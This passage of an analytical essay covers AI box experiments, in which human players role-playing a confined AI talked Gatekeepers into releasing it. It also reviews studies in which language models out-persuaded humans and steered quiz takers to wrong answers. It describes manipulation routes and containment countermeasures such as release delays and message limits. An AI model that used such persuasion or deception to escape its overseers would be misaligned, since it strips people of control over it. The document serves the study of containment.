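When a reader asked SoundLogic whether he still endorsed his decision to release the AI, he said that after some thought he did not. He attributed the release to a phase that Tuxedage had induced, which had lasted quite a while. A temporary change of mind is enough to lose the game, but the owners of a real AI could make a guard wait before acting on one. One commenter suggested scheduled breaks and a delay before any release, while other people read the transcript. Another thought that a better mind than Tuxedage could keep up the pressure across breaks. That may be true, but SoundLogic's later reversal suggests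 that a long enough delay would have prevented this release.

Alexei had called earlier releases of the AI "weak sauce" and offered to play because he thought it was easy to say no. Once he had money at stake, he worried that the AI player could invent a history in which the AI's makers had been so careful that he would feel compelled to release it. Tuxedage agreed to let him decide the facts of the story instead. Alexei reported that he still came close to losing a couple of times, and he believed he would have lost without the change.

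Tuxedage refused to blame the loss on the altered rules. Tuxedage thought the worst mistake was misreading Alexei's personality, even though the two already knew each other. Knowing a guard well is therefore not always enough to find a weakness, and Alexei also benefited from knowing Tuxedage.

The first anonymous Gatekeeper had also prepared. Knowing that Tuxedage relied on scripts, this player tricked Tuxedage into using the wrong approaches, and Tuxedage realised this only near the end. Even so, the Gatekeeper reported having had a significant chance of giving in, and thought the result might well have been different if Tuxedage had published less about the earlier games. Like LeoTal's game, this one suggests that a Gatekeeper who knows what to prepare for might hold out more easily.

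After the two losses, Tuxedage wondered whether the win against SoundLogic had been luck. The Gatekeepers' praise did little to settle this, because people who have paid $300 for a game have a reason to decide it was worth the money. Alexei thought the win showed skill. Tuxedage's later win makes pure luck somewhat less likely, but the update gives no details about how difficult that game was.

Tuxedage let some earlier opponents check the logs. LeoTal read the log of the SoundLogic game and Alexei read that of the first anonymous game, and each confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Tuxedage called LeoTal a "sorta independent authority", which seems fair, since LeoTal had played against Tuxedage but had no part in the game he checked. To fake either result, the two players would have needed the person who checked the log to lie too.

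A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* suggested a more informative check, in which a trusted person would read the conversation and report whether the AI player had bribed the Gatekeeper in real life, and whether the Gatekeeper had given in to draw attention to AI safety. This would address the main suspicions about why a Gatekeeper released the AI without making the conversation public.

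### Estimates before and after play

Before and after each game, Tuxedage asked the Gatekeeper how likely a real Oracle AI would be to win against them in a similar game. An Oracle AI is one that its makers confine and use only to answer questions. pinkgothic, who won as the AI in 2015, asked a Gatekeeper called Tarwedge the same question.

| Gatekeeper | Released the AI player? | Chance that a real AI would beat this Gatekeeper | Chance that it would beat an average person |
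|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | Yes | 30%, then 99–100% | 70%, then 99–100% |
| Alexei | No | 99%, then over 99.9% | Not reported |
| Anonymous | No | 50%, then over 80% | 80%, then over 99% |
| Tarwedge | Yes | 25%, then 90% | 80%, then 100% |

Every estimate rose, including those of the two Gatekeepers who won. A large increase makes sense for SoundLogic, because an AI better than any human at persuasion should be able to repeat what a human had done to him. Near-certainty about the average person is harder to justify from a single game against someone else. Before playing, all three Gatekeepers who answered both questions thought they would resist better than the average person.

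The players were poor at predicting their own games. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1 per cent chance of winning, raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Tarwedge gave pinkgothic no chance and also lost. Tuxedage expected to beat Alexei with 90 per cent probability and the first anonymous player with 85 per cent, but lost to both. By those estimates, the chance of losing both games was only 1.5 per cent. Tuxedage made the estimate for the Alexei game before Alexei changed the rules, but thought the change would make little difference.

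These errors are a reason to treat the estimates made after play with caution. The estimates show that the game felt more dangerous than the Gatekeepers had expected, but the players may have been no better at judging a real AI than at judging each other.

### A published win and a secret one

pinkgothic's game is unusual because both players agreed to publish the log. They used the Tuxedage rules and played for no money. pinkgothic was an experienced online role-player who expected to lose and wanted to try something new. Tarwedge planned to use up the time by controlling the conversation, and did so for about two hours before pinkgothic turned it to the question of release.

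The log contains details that the result alone would not have revealed. Tarwedge released the AI after 2 hours and 32 minutes, two minutes after the game was supposed to end. He hadn't checked the clock and could have won when time ran out. The players had also agreed beforehand that his character headed the project, and that its competent staff trusted him completely to judge whether the AI was dangerous. A third person who reviewed the game counted it as a valid win for the AI, but worried that the mention of competent staff might have made Tarwedge more willing to trust the AI they had built. She and pinkgothic thought that future games should use a neutral setting.

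The log is incomplete because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game and the players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. But readers can still see that the decisive appeal was to Tarwedge's compassion, and can judge how well it would work on someone else. pinkgothic doubted that it would work on everyone and attributed the win to "chance, not skill", by which pinkgothic meant a good approach delivered badly.

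The commenter entirelyuseless was sure they would have refused in Tarwedge's place, but still found the log convincing evidence that somebody would release a real AI. Another commenter still could not believe the result but accepted that it was apparently real, which they had not done for games whose logs were secret. Publishing the log seems to have strengthened the case that someone would release an AI, even among people who thought they could not be persuaded themselves. pinkgothic had expected Yudkowsky to object to publication, but contacted him and learned that this was a misunderstanding.

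In 2024, a Gatekeeper called datawitch released an AI played by Ra after about four hours, twice the required time. The two lived together but played in separate rooms, with no money at stake. datawitch had planned to admit that Ra's arguments were right and refuse anyway, which the rules allow, but became exhausted and gave in. datawitch expected the same approach to work faster a second time. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent, by contrast, had used knowledge of the tactics to resist them, so knowing a weakness may help some guards but not others.

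datawitch kept the log secret and thought that the conversation would have been different without the expectation of privacy. Publication may therefore change the game as well as what outsiders learn from it. One commenter, who had won as Gatekeeper and never reported it, suspected that many other uneventful wins had also gone unreported. If so, the published games overstate how often the AI player wins. Two other commenters were confident enough to offer bets at ten to one that no human could make them release the AI, with at least $10,000 of their own money at risk. An AI player would need only slightly better than a 9 per cent chance of winning to expect a profit.

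### Language models against human persuaders

Researchers have since used controlled experiments, rather than players' memories, to measure how well AI systems, mostly large language models, persuade people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, but results depended heavily on the model, the form of the conversation and the subject.

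A larger and more recent set of experiments found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted less than 14 minutes.

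The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further on the scale than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than members of the public. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to what people did with their money, as well as what they said they believed.

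This bears on the assumption that an AI could be more persuasive than a human like Tuxedage. Existing models already are, at least on policy questions and small donations. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

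Tuxedage also relied on speed, and a model could send far more text in the same time. Alexei and Tuxedage together wrote about 13,000 words in two and a half hours. The AI in these experiments would have written as much in 44 replies. Limiting the length and frequency of an AI's messages might therefore help a guard, though the guard would still face an opponent as persuasive as a champion debater. Such limits might help less against appeals to sympathy, which need few facts, and a Gatekeeper is free to ignore facts anyway.

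The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. A delay before releasing the AI could let its influence fade, but nobody measured how much of the effect disappeared in the first few days.

The participants had no particular reason to resist, and it is much easier to move someone a few points on a scale than to get them to do something they have resolved not to do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) put participants in a position closer to the guard's. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Each question had two possible answers. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

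The first experiment involved 1,242 people. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time when advised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, and 59.9 per cent when advised by a human. When the assigned answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7 and 35.4 per cent of the time. Those last two figures include mistakes people would have made anyway. Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Misleading advice from Claude reduced this to 55.1 per cent, and misleading advice from a human reduced it to 62.4 per cent.

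Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, and its lead over human persuaders, which started at about 13 points, shrank by about one point with each question. After people stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Trust in human persuaders did not fall in this way. A guard who catches an AI lying might likewise become harder to persuade, although a more capable AI might avoid getting caught.

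Even these quiz takers were in a weaker position than a Gatekeeper, who knows from the start which answer wins and can give it every time without giving a reason. The quiz takers often did not know the right answer, and because some of the advice was good, refusing all of it would have cost them money. But they exchanged only two or three rounds of messages with Claude about each question, whereas LeoTal apparently faced Tuxedage for six hours.
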